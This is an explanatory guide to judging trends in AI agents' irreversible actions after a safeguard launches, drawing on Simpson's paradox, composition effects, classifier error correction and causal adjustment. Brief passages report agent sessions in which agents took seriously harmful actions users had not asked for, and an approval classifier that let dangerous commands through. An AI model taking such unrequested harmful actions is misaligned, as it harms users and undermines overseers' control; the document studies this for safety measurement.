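Actions within a category should also have similar irreversible rates. Anthropic points out that a task labelled "debugging" could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. On the example platform, customer messaging's 5% rate before the launch could combine ordinary enquiries (three-quarters of actions, at 2%) with billing notices (one-quarter, at 14%). If billing notices grew to half, the category's rate would rise to 8%, and the analyst would mistake a change in the mix for a change in behaviour.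 To check for this, the analyst can divide a category by customer, product or type of request and compare the rates. Dividing it by the tool the agent called would bring back the earlier problem.

The categories must stay the same over time. Appel and colleagues sorted conversations using O*NET, a US list of the tasks for each occupation. They also had Claude group similar requests from the bottom up, so that help with cover letters fell under a broader cluster on job applications. Bottom-up clusters are good for finding uses that a standard list misses, but their boundaries may change in a new round of clustering, so a fixed list is safer for measuring trends. An analyst who adds a category to the list should also relabel the earlier period, although a category that had no conversations then will still have no earlier rate.

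### The cost of fine categories

Narrow task categories contain few actions, and irreversible actions are rare. If the true rate of irreversible actions is 0.5%, a category with 200 actions has a 37% chance of containing none. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, an analyst needs about 5,000 actions, and in practice more, because actions by the same user tend to resemble each other.

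Privacy rules also limit how small a category can be. In their 2025 data, Appel and colleagues dropped any cell (for example, one task in one country) with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts. For bottom-up clusters, they required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. These thresholds can hide the cases that a safety team wants to find. Anthropic notes that its study of agents leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform.

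The threshold can also change a result substantially. Anthropic used time savings on individual tasks to estimate how much AI could add to US productivity growth. When it counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of one million, the estimate was 1.8 percentage points a year. When it included tasks with as few as 15, the estimate rose to around 5 points because many more tasks qualified. A fixed threshold also admits more categories as a sample grows, because 15 conversations are 0.015% of 100,000 but only 0.0015% of a million.

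Merging small categories is usually better than deleting them, because the parts still add up to the pooled share. The analyst can move them into a broader category with similar rates, or into "other", and apply the same merger to both periods.

### The rise of "directive" conversations

A false trend can also appear when a company changes the classifier that assigns the labels. The best-documented case concerns directive conversations on Claude.ai, in which a user hands over a complete task. Their share rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Anthropic counts these as automation, along with "feedback loops", in which users automate a task but give Claude feedback as needed. It counts conversations as augmentation if people use Claude to learn, collaborate on a task or check their own work.

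| Conversations from | Classifier | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | Earlier model | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| August 2025, relabelled | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 45% | – |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Appel and colleagues interpreted the rise as a sign that users were trusting Claude with more autonomy, and they tested two other explanations. The first was the new classifier. When they relabelled the August conversations, they found that the classifier had added four points to automation, half of the eight-point rise since the first report. If all four points came from directive conversations, the directive share in August would have been about 35% without the new classifier. The directive share would then have risen by eight points instead of twelve, assuming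 that the model used for the first report labelled conversations as Sonnet 3.7 did.

Appel and colleagues also checked whether the task mix had changed. Directive conversations had become more common across a wide range of occupational categories, and they concluded that people had really changed how they interacted with Claude. This result is good evidence against one kind of composition effect. If usage had only shifted from occupational categories with low directive shares to ones with high shares, the share within each category would have stayed the same.

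But the check doesn't show that any individual user changed. New users can raise the directive share in every occupation at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that existing users in each occupation had stayed at 27%, and that newcomers with a share of 45% had accounted for two-thirds of conversations. Every occupation would then have reached 39%. Anthropic later found a difference in that direction. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to hand over whole tasks than newer users. Appel and colleagues mention a changing user base as a possible cause in their main text. To rule it out, they would have had to follow the same accounts over time.

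By November 2025 the directive share had fallen to 32%, and augmentation was back to just over half of conversations. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the trend, and suggested that new features such as memory and file creation had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But the classifier had changed again, and the sample now included subscribers to Max, the most expensive individual plan. Anthropic calls the effects of changing classifiers modest, but the earlier change had shifted automation by four points, as much as it fell between August and November. The seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to attribute to the classifier.

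Anthropic still sees a longer-term trend toward automation. The data give this some support, but the directive share in November was only five points above its starting level, and the classifier had changed at least twice by then. The rise is therefore weak evidence about users' trust.

### How to change a classifier

Relabelling the same conversations, as Appel and colleagues did, isolates the difference between two classifiers but doesn't show which is closer to the truth. For that, the analyst needs each classifier's error rates, which follow from its sensitivity (the fraction of irreversible actions it labels correctly) and its specificity (the fraction of reversible actions it labels correctly). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and so would give a 30% score to a system that never answered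 correctly.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The measured share combines correct detections and false alarms:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

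False alarms matter most when the measured event is rare. If 0.95% of actions are irreversible, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will flag about 0.95% of actions, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If a new version has the same sensitivity but 99.5% specificity, it will flag 1.35% of the same actions. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is half the rise on the example platform.

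A fairly accurate classifier can still be unsuitable for measuring rare actions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-alarm rate was 3.2%. A classifier with those error rates would show the example platform's rise from 0.95% to 1.75% as a rise from 4.0% to 4.7%. The correction would recover the true figures only if the analyst knew the error rates very precisely. When the measured share is below the false-alarm rate, the correction gives a negative number, which the study replaces with zero.

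Error rates can also differ between groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one set of error rates to two groups can bias a comparison or even reverse its direction. The same could happen with two periods if the later one contains kinds of work that the classifier finds harder to label. An analyst who needs to replace a classifier can guard against this as follows:

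1. Save a random sample of actions from each period, with enough of the surrounding text to label them.
2. Run both versions of the classifier on both samples. The effect of the new version may differ between the periods because the task mix does.
3. Have people label part of each sample without seeing the classifiers' answers. A random thousand actions would include only about ten irreversible ones, so add more of the actions that either version flagged, and weight the results to match the full sample.
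4. Estimate the sensitivity and specificity of each version in each period, and correct each share with its own error rates. To establish a false-alarm rate below about 0.1%, people must label around 3,000 reversible actions without finding a single false alarm.
5. Calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. The peer-review study did this by redrawing its papers and error rates at random 10,000 times. For agent data, redraw whole customers or users instead of single actions.
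6. Publish the old and new series side by side for the overlapping period, and mark the switch on the chart.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. When Sufi re-rated agent tools for recoverability, barely half of the new ratings matched the originals. Before labelling begins, the company should write rules for doubtful cases, such as a shared document that a customer might already have opened, and have two people label each action independently.

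## Check whether the overall trend reverses within groups

After settling the task categories, the analyst can compare the rates within them before and after the launch. On the example platform, both rates fell.

| Task category | Share of actions, before | Share of actions, after | Irreversible rate, before | Irreversible rate, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 90% | 62.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
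| Customer messaging | 10% | 37.5% | 5% | 4% |
| **All** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.95%** | **1.75%** |

The pooled share rose by 84% while the rate in each category fell by a fifth. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses within every group. According to the encyclopedia article *Simpson's paradox* (2023), Karl Pearson and colleagues described a similar effect in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903. Edward Simpson wrote about it in 1951, and Colin Blyth named it after him in 1972.

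A reversal is evidence that the safeguard didn't make people careless, because carelessness would normally raise the rate in at least one category. It isn't conclusive, since whether to believe the pooled or the separate figures depends on why the mix changed.

### When a reversal can occur

*Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits Blyth with pointing out that a reversal needs different weights (here, different task mixes) on the two sides of the comparison. If the task mix is the same in both periods and the rate falls for every type of task, the pooled share must fall too.

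With two categories, it's easy to work out how far the mix must shift. Let *c* be the later coding rate, *m* the later messaging rate and *w* the later fraction of actions that are messaging. The later pooled share is *c* + *w*(*m* − *c*). If *P* is the earlier pooled share, the pooled share rises when:

*w* > (*P* − *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*)

On the example platform, this is (0.95 − 0.4) ÷ (4 − 0.4), or 15.3%. Messaging had to grow from 10% to more than 15.3% of actions to outweigh the fall in both rates, and it grew to 37.5%. Among existing users it grew only to 15%, just short of the threshold, so their pooled share fell slightly, from 0.95% to 0.94%.

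*Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives two conditions that are necessary for a trend to reverse within groups, however many groups there are. The mix of groups must change along with the variable of interest, which here is time, and the groups must have different rates. The second condition is often easy to meet in data on AI agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 84.0% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) for routine chores but only 55.4% of those meant to improve performance.

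At least one category's later rate must also be higher than the earlier pooled share, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. If the messaging rate had fallen below 0.95%, no change in the mix could have raised the pooled share.

An analyst may suspect a shift towards some risky kind of action without labels for it. Cornfield and colleagues faced a similar problem in 1959, when they considered whether a hidden trait could explain why smokers got lung cancer more often. *Odds are the sign is right* (Knaeble and Chan, 2018) recounts their argument that any such trait would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, and nobody had found one.

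The same reasoning gives a quick check for agent data. The example platform's pooled share grew by a factor of 1.84. A shift towards one risky kind of action can explain the whole increase only if that kind's fraction of all actions grew by at least that factor and its irreversible rate was at least 1.84 times the rate of other actions. Customer messaging meets both requirements, since its fraction grew 3.75-fold and its rate was ten times the coding rate. Growth from 10% to 15% of all actions would have been too small. Meeting both requirements doesn't prove that a reversal occurred. In Knaeble and Chan's simulations, only about 8% of the random tables that met Cornfield's condition had a reversal in both groups.

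### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known case of Simpson's paradox comes from the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications for autumn 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, 277 more women would have got in.

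However, each department mostly made its own admissions decisions. Bickel and colleagues could compare the treatment of men and women in 85 departments. Four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. Most of the overall shortfall of 277 women did not appear in the comparisons within departments.

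This happened because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues therefore multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there, and added up the results to get the number of women they would expect Berkeley to admit. Berkeley had admitted 60 more than that. They had to assume that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally qualified, which the admissions data could not confirm.

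The best-known table comes from a later textbook. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) lists the six largest departments.

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Applications from men | Applications from women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
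| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| **All six** | **45%** | **30%** | **2,691** | **1,835** |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, but only 7% of the women did.

Women did slightly worse than men in departments C and E, so the trend doesn't reverse in every group. Knaeble and Chan use the term "adjusted reversal" for cases where the average gap within groups, weighted by group size, has the opposite sign from the pooled gap. Across these six departments, that weighted average puts women about four points ahead. Nearly all of that lead comes from department A, to which only 108 women applied. An analyst who finds an adjusted reversal should report the figures for every group, because a single group may be responsible for it.

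### Comment length on Reddit

Reddit, a discussion site, is a closer match to a growing agent platform. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues analysed 1.17 billion Reddit comments posted between October 2007 and December 2014 in *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2015). Average comment length fell from 204 in 2008 to 174 in 2013, probably in characters, though their table doesn't give the unit. Someone running the site could easily have concluded that people were putting in less effort.

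Barbosa and colleagues then grouped users by the year of their first post. The following figures from their table compare 2010 with 2013.

| Year of first post | Average length in 2010 | Average length in 2013 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2007 or earlier | 223 | 244 |
| 2008 | 204 | 225 |
| 2009 | 189 | 214 |
| 2010 | 184 | 199 |
| 2011 | – | 177 |
| 2012 | – | 167 |
| 2013 | – | 164 |
| **All users** | **193** | **174** |

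Every group present in both years wrote longer comments in 2013, by 15 to 25 characters, yet the overall average fell by 19. The newer users wrote shorter comments, and there were far more of them.

Comments could also have become longer within a group because people who wrote short ones had left. To check this, Barbosa and colleagues divided the groups again by how long each user stayed. Comment length rose both for users who stayed a short time and for those who stayed a long time. The people who wrote the longest comments also tended to leave sooner, which would have pulled the averages down. So users do seem to have written longer comments over time.

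The same check gave the opposite answer for the number of posts. Within each joining year, the average number of posts per active user rose over time because the less active users left, and those who remained had posted a lot from the beginning. A trend within a group can therefore be a composition effect too. On an agent platform, the rate of irreversible actions among customers who joined last year could rise only because the most cautious ones had cancelled.

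### Human co-authors and AI agents

A reversal found with one grouping can also shrink or disappear when the analyst accounts for another factor. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the pull requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that didn't. If we took these rates at face value, we would conclude that human involvement made the agents' work less likely to be accepted.

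But Codex produced 65% of the pull requests. Maintainers merged most of these, and only 1.2% of them credited a co-author. Within four of the five agents, pull requests with a co-author were merged more often. The gap was 41 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 34 for Devin, while the gaps for the other three were small enough to be due to chance.

When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same code repository, Devin's gap fell to 1.6 points. Copilot's fell to 36 points, and then to 5 when they also left out pull requests with only one commit, many of which were unfinished drafts. Only 38 Copilot pull requests with multiple commits had no co-author, so they could not rule out a moderate benefit from co-authors. But the data no longer clearly supported either the pooled finding that co-authors hurt or the separated finding that they helped.

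Similarly, the fall in both categories on the example platform may not hold for individual customers or for narrower types of messaging.

### Testing a grouping

The simplest test compares the direction of the pooled trend with the direction inside each group. Alipourfard and colleagues automated this comparison and applied it to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They wanted to know what made people more likely to accept an answer as the best one. Their program does the following for each pair of variables, such as an answer's position in a session and the length of that session:

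1. Fit a trend to all the data. Score it +1 if it rises, −1 if it falls and 0 if it is not statistically significant.
2. Divide the data into groups by the second variable, and score the trend in each group in the same way.
3. Average the groups' scores. Flag the pair if the sign of the average differs from the pooled score.

One of the pairs it flagged was an answer's position in a session and the session's length. In the pooled data, later answers had a higher acceptance rate, but among sessions of the same length, the acceptance rate fell with each successive answer. People who wrote many answers in one session wrote better ones throughout, and only they wrote the later answers.

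For the example platform, the pooled trend scores +1 and both categories score −1, so the program would flag the task category. But when events are rare, every group may be too small to show a significant trend. The groups then all score 0, and the program flags the pair even if every rate moved in the same direction as the pooled share. The program also gives a tiny group the same weight as a huge one. An analyst should check the size and margin of error of each group's change as well as its sign.

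*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) proposes a different check, the shuffle test. The analyst shuffles the data so that the trend should disappear, then checks whether it does. If the trend remains in the pooled data but disappears within groups, the mix of groups may be producing it.

Lerman illustrates the test with a study of whether limited budgets make online shoppers wait between purchases. In the pooled data, people who had waited longer spent a larger share of their budget on the next item. The trend remained when the researchers randomly shuffled the prices, because frequent buyers tend to buy cheaper things and account for most of the short waits. Among shoppers with exactly five purchases, the trend disappeared in the shuffled data but remained in the real data. The test therefore showed that mixing different shoppers could produce the trend, but the results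 within this group were still consistent with the budget explanation.

To use the test on a change in irreversible actions, an analyst can adapt it as follows:

1. Leave the date and the task category of every action as they are.
2. Within each category, randomly redistribute the labels "irreversible" and "reversible" among the actions from both periods.
3. Recalculate the rate in each category. It should now be about the same in both periods.
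4. Recalculate the pooled share in each period. If it still rises, the change in the mix is enough to produce a rise by itself.
5. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times to see how much the results vary by chance.

On the example platform, the shuffle would give a coding rate of about 0.44% and a messaging rate of about 4.12% in both periods. The pooled share would still rise, from about 0.81% to 1.82%. Since the shuffle removed any change within the categories, this rise must come from the change in mix. The analyst has to shuffle labels within each category, because shuffling all three million together would give a pooled share of about 1.48% in both periods whether or not the mix had mattered.

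Both tests cover only the grouping the analyst chooses. If the important difference is between customers, a test by task category can miss it.

### Searching for groupings, and finding them by chance

When nobody knows which grouping matters, a program can search for it. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman describe such a search in a second paper, *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018). The program first chooses where to divide each variable, so that the outcome varies as little as possible within groups and as much as possible between them. It creates at most 20 groups with at least 100 observations each. It then fits a trend to each group and counts a reversal if more than half of these trends differ in sign from the pooled trend. Finally, it tests whether the trends within the groups are statistically significant and ranks the groupings by how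 well they explain the outcome.

The search picked out 8 of 110 possible groupings on Stack Exchange, 32 of 342 on the learning site Khan Academy and 51 of 462 on the language site Duolingo. It found some plausible differences, such as between experienced and inexperienced users. But its settings would not suit irreversible actions, because at the example platform's starting rate a group of 100 actions would contain only about one irreversible action. A search that uses outcomes to group actions may also group them by the tool the agent called, which brings back the problem of categories that are irreversible by definition.

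The more groupings an analyst tries, the more likely one of them will show a reversal by chance. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018) cites a proof that one in 60 randomly generated tables with two periods, two groups and two outcomes contains a reversal. At that rate, an analyst who tried 20 unrelated groupings would have a 29% chance of finding at least one. Real logs aren't random tables, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A company that wants to show its safeguard isn't to blame will be tempted to keep trying new groupings until it finds a reversal.

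Bickel and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for biased departments. The department with the strongest bias against women had a result that would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000, but they had picked it out of 85 departments. If *p* is the probability of such a result in one department, the probability of at least one in *n* departments is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which here is 5.7%. Similarly, 85 fair departments would produce about four significant results at the usual 5% level. Berkeley had ten, so some of them were probably due to chance.

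An analyst can reduce this risk by choosing the groupings from the inventory of changes before looking at any rates, and by reporting how many groupings they tried. If they have to search for groupings, they can search in the data from half of the customers and check the result on the other half. Splitting by customer is safer than splitting by action, because one customer's actions resemble each other and would make the two halves agree too easily if they appeared in both.

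Another option is to check other periods. Bickel and colleagues repeated their calculation for the four previous years and found between 4 fewer and 25 more women than expected, with no significant differences. Their finding that departments had not discriminated against women held in every year, but the apparent bias in favour of women appeared only in 1973.

### When cautious newcomers hide a change

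A company is most likely to look for a reversal when its irreversible-action share has risen, but a change in the mix of users or tasks can also hide a real increase. In an invented example, existing users' irreversible-action share rises from 1.0% to 1.4% after a safeguard launches. Meanwhile, new users join and take as many actions as the existing users, and 0.4% of the new users' actions are irreversible. The pooled share falls from 1.0% to 0.9%, the average of 1.4% and 0.4%.

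The company could announce that its safeguard had made agents safer even though irreversible actions had become 40% more common among continuing users. At these rates, the overall rate would fall once new users accounted for more than 40% of all actions. On Reddit, newcomers' short comments similarly hide the growing length of everyone else's.

The same could happen to Claude Code's automatic-approval rate, which is about half as high among new users as among experienced ones. Rapid growth in sign-ups could hold down the pooled rate even as each user became more permissive. Separating the groups is therefore also useful when a metric is flat or falling.

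Opposite changes in two groups can also cancel out. Bickel and colleagues imagine one department that admits 50 too few women and another that admits 50 too many. Their measure, which adds up the differences across departments, would then be zero. An agent platform could have the same problem if coding customers became more careful while messaging customers became less careful.

### Large composition effects without a reversal

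A change in the mix can dominate a pooled figure even when no trend reverses. Bickel and colleagues show this with two invented departments, machismatics and social warfare. Machismatics admits half of its applicants of each sex, and social warfare admits a third of each. Most of the men apply to machismatics and most of the women to social warfare, so the two departments together admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women, even though men and women have the same chance in each department.

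The rates can even move in the same direction as the pooled share. Suppose the example platform's coding rate had risen from 0.5% to 0.51% and its messaging rate from 5% to 5.1%, with the same change in the task mix as before. Each rate would have risen by only 2%, but the pooled share would have risen by 135%, from 0.95% to 2.23%. A test for Simpson's paradox would show no reversal, and an analyst who relied on it could mistake a change that came almost entirely from the mix for a general loss of care.

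## Decide which changes of task count as behaviour

The pooled share on the example platform rose while the rate in each category fell, and both calculations are correct. To decide which of them describes users' behaviour, an analyst has to know why the task mix changed, which the counts of actions don't show.

### One table, two right answers

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, illustrates the problem with invented figures for 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

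| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| **All** | **20 of 40 (50%)** | **16 of 40 (40%)** |

Suppose group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often whether or not they take the drug, and more of them took it, which makes the drug look better than it is. The separate figures for men and women are right, so a doctor shouldn't prescribe the drug.

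Now suppose that group 1 is patients with low blood pressure after the treatment and group 2 is patients with high blood pressure. Three-quarters of the treated patients had low blood pressure, compared with a quarter of the untreated patients. If the drug caused that difference, lowering blood pressure is one of the ways it helps people recover, and comparing patients with the same blood pressure leaves out that benefit. The doctor should then rely on the overall figures and prescribe the drug.

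Pearl credits Lindley and Novick's *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981) with showing that an analyst can't use any statistical criterion to decide which table to use. A larger sample wouldn't help, because every number is the same in both stories. More groupings wouldn't help either. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the researchers also account for parents' income.

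### Confounders and mediators

The two stories are easiest to tell apart in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Both diagrams have arrows to recovery from the drug and from the third variable. In the first, an arrow also runs from gender to the drug, because gender influences who takes it. Gender is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the exposure (here, taking the drug) and the outcome. In the second, an arrow runs from the drug to blood pressure. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable that the exposure changes and that in turn affects the outcome.

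To estimate the total effect of an exposure, an analyst should adjust for confounders but not mediators. Pearl's more general back-door criterion requires the analyst to block every path between exposure and outcome that starts with an arrow into the exposure, without adjusting for anything the exposure changes.

The order of events doesn't settle which variables to adjust for. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, considers whether birth weight affects blood pressure later in life. If birth weight influences current weight, which influences blood pressure, the unadjusted comparison gives the total effect. But if a shared cause, possibly genetic, produces both weights, the analyst needs to adjust for current weight, although it comes decades after birth. Arah stresses that choosing between these causal diagrams requires knowledge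 from outside the data. An analyst who chooses the wrong diagram will get the wrong answer even if they apply the adjustment rule correctly.

Sometimes people want to know the direct effect, which is the part of the total effect that doesn't pass through a mediator. At Berkeley, applicants' sex influenced which department they applied to, so department was a mediator. Bickel and colleagues separated the departments anyway, because they were asking how each department treated the men and women who applied to it.

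### Task choice on the example platform

On an agent platform, the exposure is the safeguard and the outcome is an irreversible action. The example platform's new enterprise customer arrived in the same months as the safeguard. If the customer would have joined without the safeguard, the resulting change in the platform's task mix is a composition effect, and the analyst should remove it before judging the safeguard.

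Existing users also raised customer messaging from 10% to 15% of their actions. If the safeguard made them comfortable handing over more messages, their choice of task is a mediator of the safeguard's effect and may be a form of risk compensation. Adjusting for task category would remove this response along with the effect of the new customer's task mix.

The analyst can count a change of tasks as part of users' response to the safeguard by adjusting for who the users are but not for what they do. Existing users took 9,500 irreversible actions out of a million before the launch and 9,400 out of a million after it, so the safeguard seems to have had little net effect. The rates in both categories fell by a fifth, which would have cut the total to 7,600 if the task mix had stayed the same, but the move towards messaging added 1,800 back. If the safeguard caused both changes, existing users'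 response to it offset about 95% of the reduction. If a busy sales season caused the move, none of the offset was a response to the safeguard.

Offsetting can be a sensible trade rather than carelessness, as when a user hands over more messages because a good safeguard catches the bad ones. Winston and colleagues infer that drivers made a similar trade, using the added safety of airbags to make quicker trips. Whether it is a good trade depends on how many mistakes get through. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and the automatic classifier would have let through 116 of the same commands. At those rates, dangerous commands would have to become nearly eight times as common before the classifier let through as many as the testers did. People working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers were, which would make the margin smaller.

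### Three questions and their figures

| Question | Figure to use | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| How much irreversible activity does the platform carry? | Pooled share | 0.95% | 1.75% |
| | Number of irreversible actions | 9,500 | 35,000 |
| How do users behave on a given task? | Coding rate | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| | Messaging rate | 5% | 4% |
| How much risk do the same users now take in total? | Existing users' share, with the tasks they chose | 0.95% | 0.94% |
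| | Existing users' irreversible actions | 9,500 | 9,400 |

A team that handles complaints and insurance needs the answer to the first question, because its workload depends on the 35,000 actions, regardless of who took them or why. The second question suits a designer who wants to know whether people supervise a typical coding or messaging job differently. Risk compensation mainly concerns the third question, where the count of irreversible actions matters as much as their share. If existing users had doubled their activity at a share of 0.94%, they would have taken 18,800 irreversible actions.

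The rates for a given task measure care less reliably when users choose their tasks. Existing users' messaging grew from 100,000 actions to 150,000. Suppose the original 100,000 came from people in a hurry, who still let 5% become irreversible, and the 50,000 new ones came from people who used to write their own messages and who check every draft. If 2% of the new actions were irreversible, the total would be 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000, or 4% of 150,000, which matches the data. The messaging rate would have fallen from 5% to 4% although nobody had become more careful.

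Arah warns of this problem when explaining why a direct effect can be impossible to estimate. If something unmeasured, such as time pressure, influences both the mediator and the outcome, adjusting for the mediator introduces a bias that the unadjusted figure doesn't have. The analyst can look for this bias by comparing the rate on messaging work that users already delegated before the launch with the rate on messaging work they began delegating afterwards.

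### Do safeguards change what people delegate?

Companies often promote safeguards as a reason to delegate more. Claude Code's checkpoints save the state of the code before each change so users can return to it. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* says they let people "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Checkpoints cover Claude's own edits but not the shell commands it runs, some of which can delete data or change a live system. A user who felt protected by checkpoints and began approving such commands more freely would be taking a risk that checkpoints don't reduce.

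Users describe a similar willingness. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But the developers' reported practices don't show the same link. Across 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard, use of the safeguard was never significantly associated with how much autonomy a developer granted. A survey of this size could miss a weak association, and it covered habits at one moment, not changes after a launch.

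The agent's developer may also respond to its own safeguard. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that once mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let an agent guess more often instead of asking for confirmation. The rate of irreversible actions on a given task could then rise even if users' habits stay the same. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in production systems with multiple agents.

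Simple comparisons of people with and without a safeguard don't show whether the safeguard changed their behaviour. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode (the automatic classifier) submit about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may have led them to submit more, or busy teams may have adopted it sooner.

Comparing only a selected part of the data can mislead too. Anthropic graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Those percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total,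 the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence that auto mode catches more, because it tested people and the classifier on the same commands.

### Timing and users without the safeguard

If existing users were already moving towards messaging before anyone knew about the safeguard, the safeguard did not start the move. The relevant date is the announcement, since users may prepare for a feature they expect. Anthropic announced the new default for auto mode on August 7, 2026, a week before it took effect.

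A change that begins just after a launch is weaker evidence, because companies often launch several things together. Anthropic introduced checkpoints alongside an extension for a popular code editor and a new default model. If users had started delegating larger jobs that week, you couldn't tell from the date alone which of these was responsible.

Users who never encountered the safeguard provide a useful comparison. Suppose the example platform had launched it on only one of two plans. If messaging also rose from 10% to 15% on the other plan, the likely explanation would be a common cause, such as a busy season. If it stayed at 10% there, the evidence that users were responding to the safeguard would be much stronger. This comparison also accounts for gradual changes in users' habits. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents an experimental coding agent, surveyed 21 software engineers and found that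 their preferences for oversight evolved, so some change is likely even without a launch.

Anthropic's rollout allows a comparison of this kind. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, while Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. An analyst should compare everyone on the first set of plans with everyone on the second, whether or not they used auto mode, because those who opted in or out may differ from the rest. Comparing the change in each group would be best, since large enterprises and individual subscribers had different task mixes to begin with. People on the first set of plans who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch, so the comparison would probably understate the effect on people whose settings did change.

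### A new integration

Suppose the platform releases an email connector in the same month as the safeguard, and existing users begin sending customer messages through the agent. The increase may reflect only the new opportunity, since they couldn't send these messages through the agent before. The analyst can compare users who received only the connector with otherwise similar users who received both. If messaging rose by four percentage points in the first group and five in the second, the connector accounts for most of the increase and the safeguard for at most about one point.

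The classification changes if the company released the connector only because the safeguard made it safe enough. The connector is then one of the safeguard's effects, so the extra messaging counts toward the safeguard's total effect on the platform. The extra messaging still isn't evidence that users feel protected and take more risks. Internal launch documents would show whether the connector's release depended on the safeguard.

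### New work from an employer

An employee may delegate riskier tasks because a manager assigned those tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes non-technical staff at OpenAI who regularly use Codex for coding, automation and other technical work outside their job descriptions. Usage logs alone wouldn't show whether they chose this work or someone assigned it to them.

Employers often control the safeguard as well. When Anthropic first released auto mode, a team's administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Garner Health later made it the default for all 550 of its employees. If an employer turns on a safeguard and then assigns the agent riskier work because of it, the employer may be showing risk compensation even though no employee has changed. The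 analyst should therefore treat the customer, not the individual user, as the decision-maker.

A change that reaches a whole team on the same day suggests that someone assigned it, while one that spreads from person to person suggests individual choice. The analyst should also ask what share of the work people still do themselves. Suppose a help desk sent 10,000 replies a month, 1,000 of them through the agent, and the agent now sends 1,500. If the help desk's total has grown to 15,000, it still delegates a tenth of its replies and has more customers to answer. If the total is still 10,000, the help desk has chosen to hand over a larger share.

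### A customer who joined because of the safeguard

The example platform's new customer took 25,600 irreversible actions after the launch. If it signed up because of the safeguard, those actions are part of the safeguard's total effect on the amount of irreversible activity on the platform. They are still a composition effect in an analysis of whether existing users have changed, because the customer has no earlier behaviour on the platform to compare.

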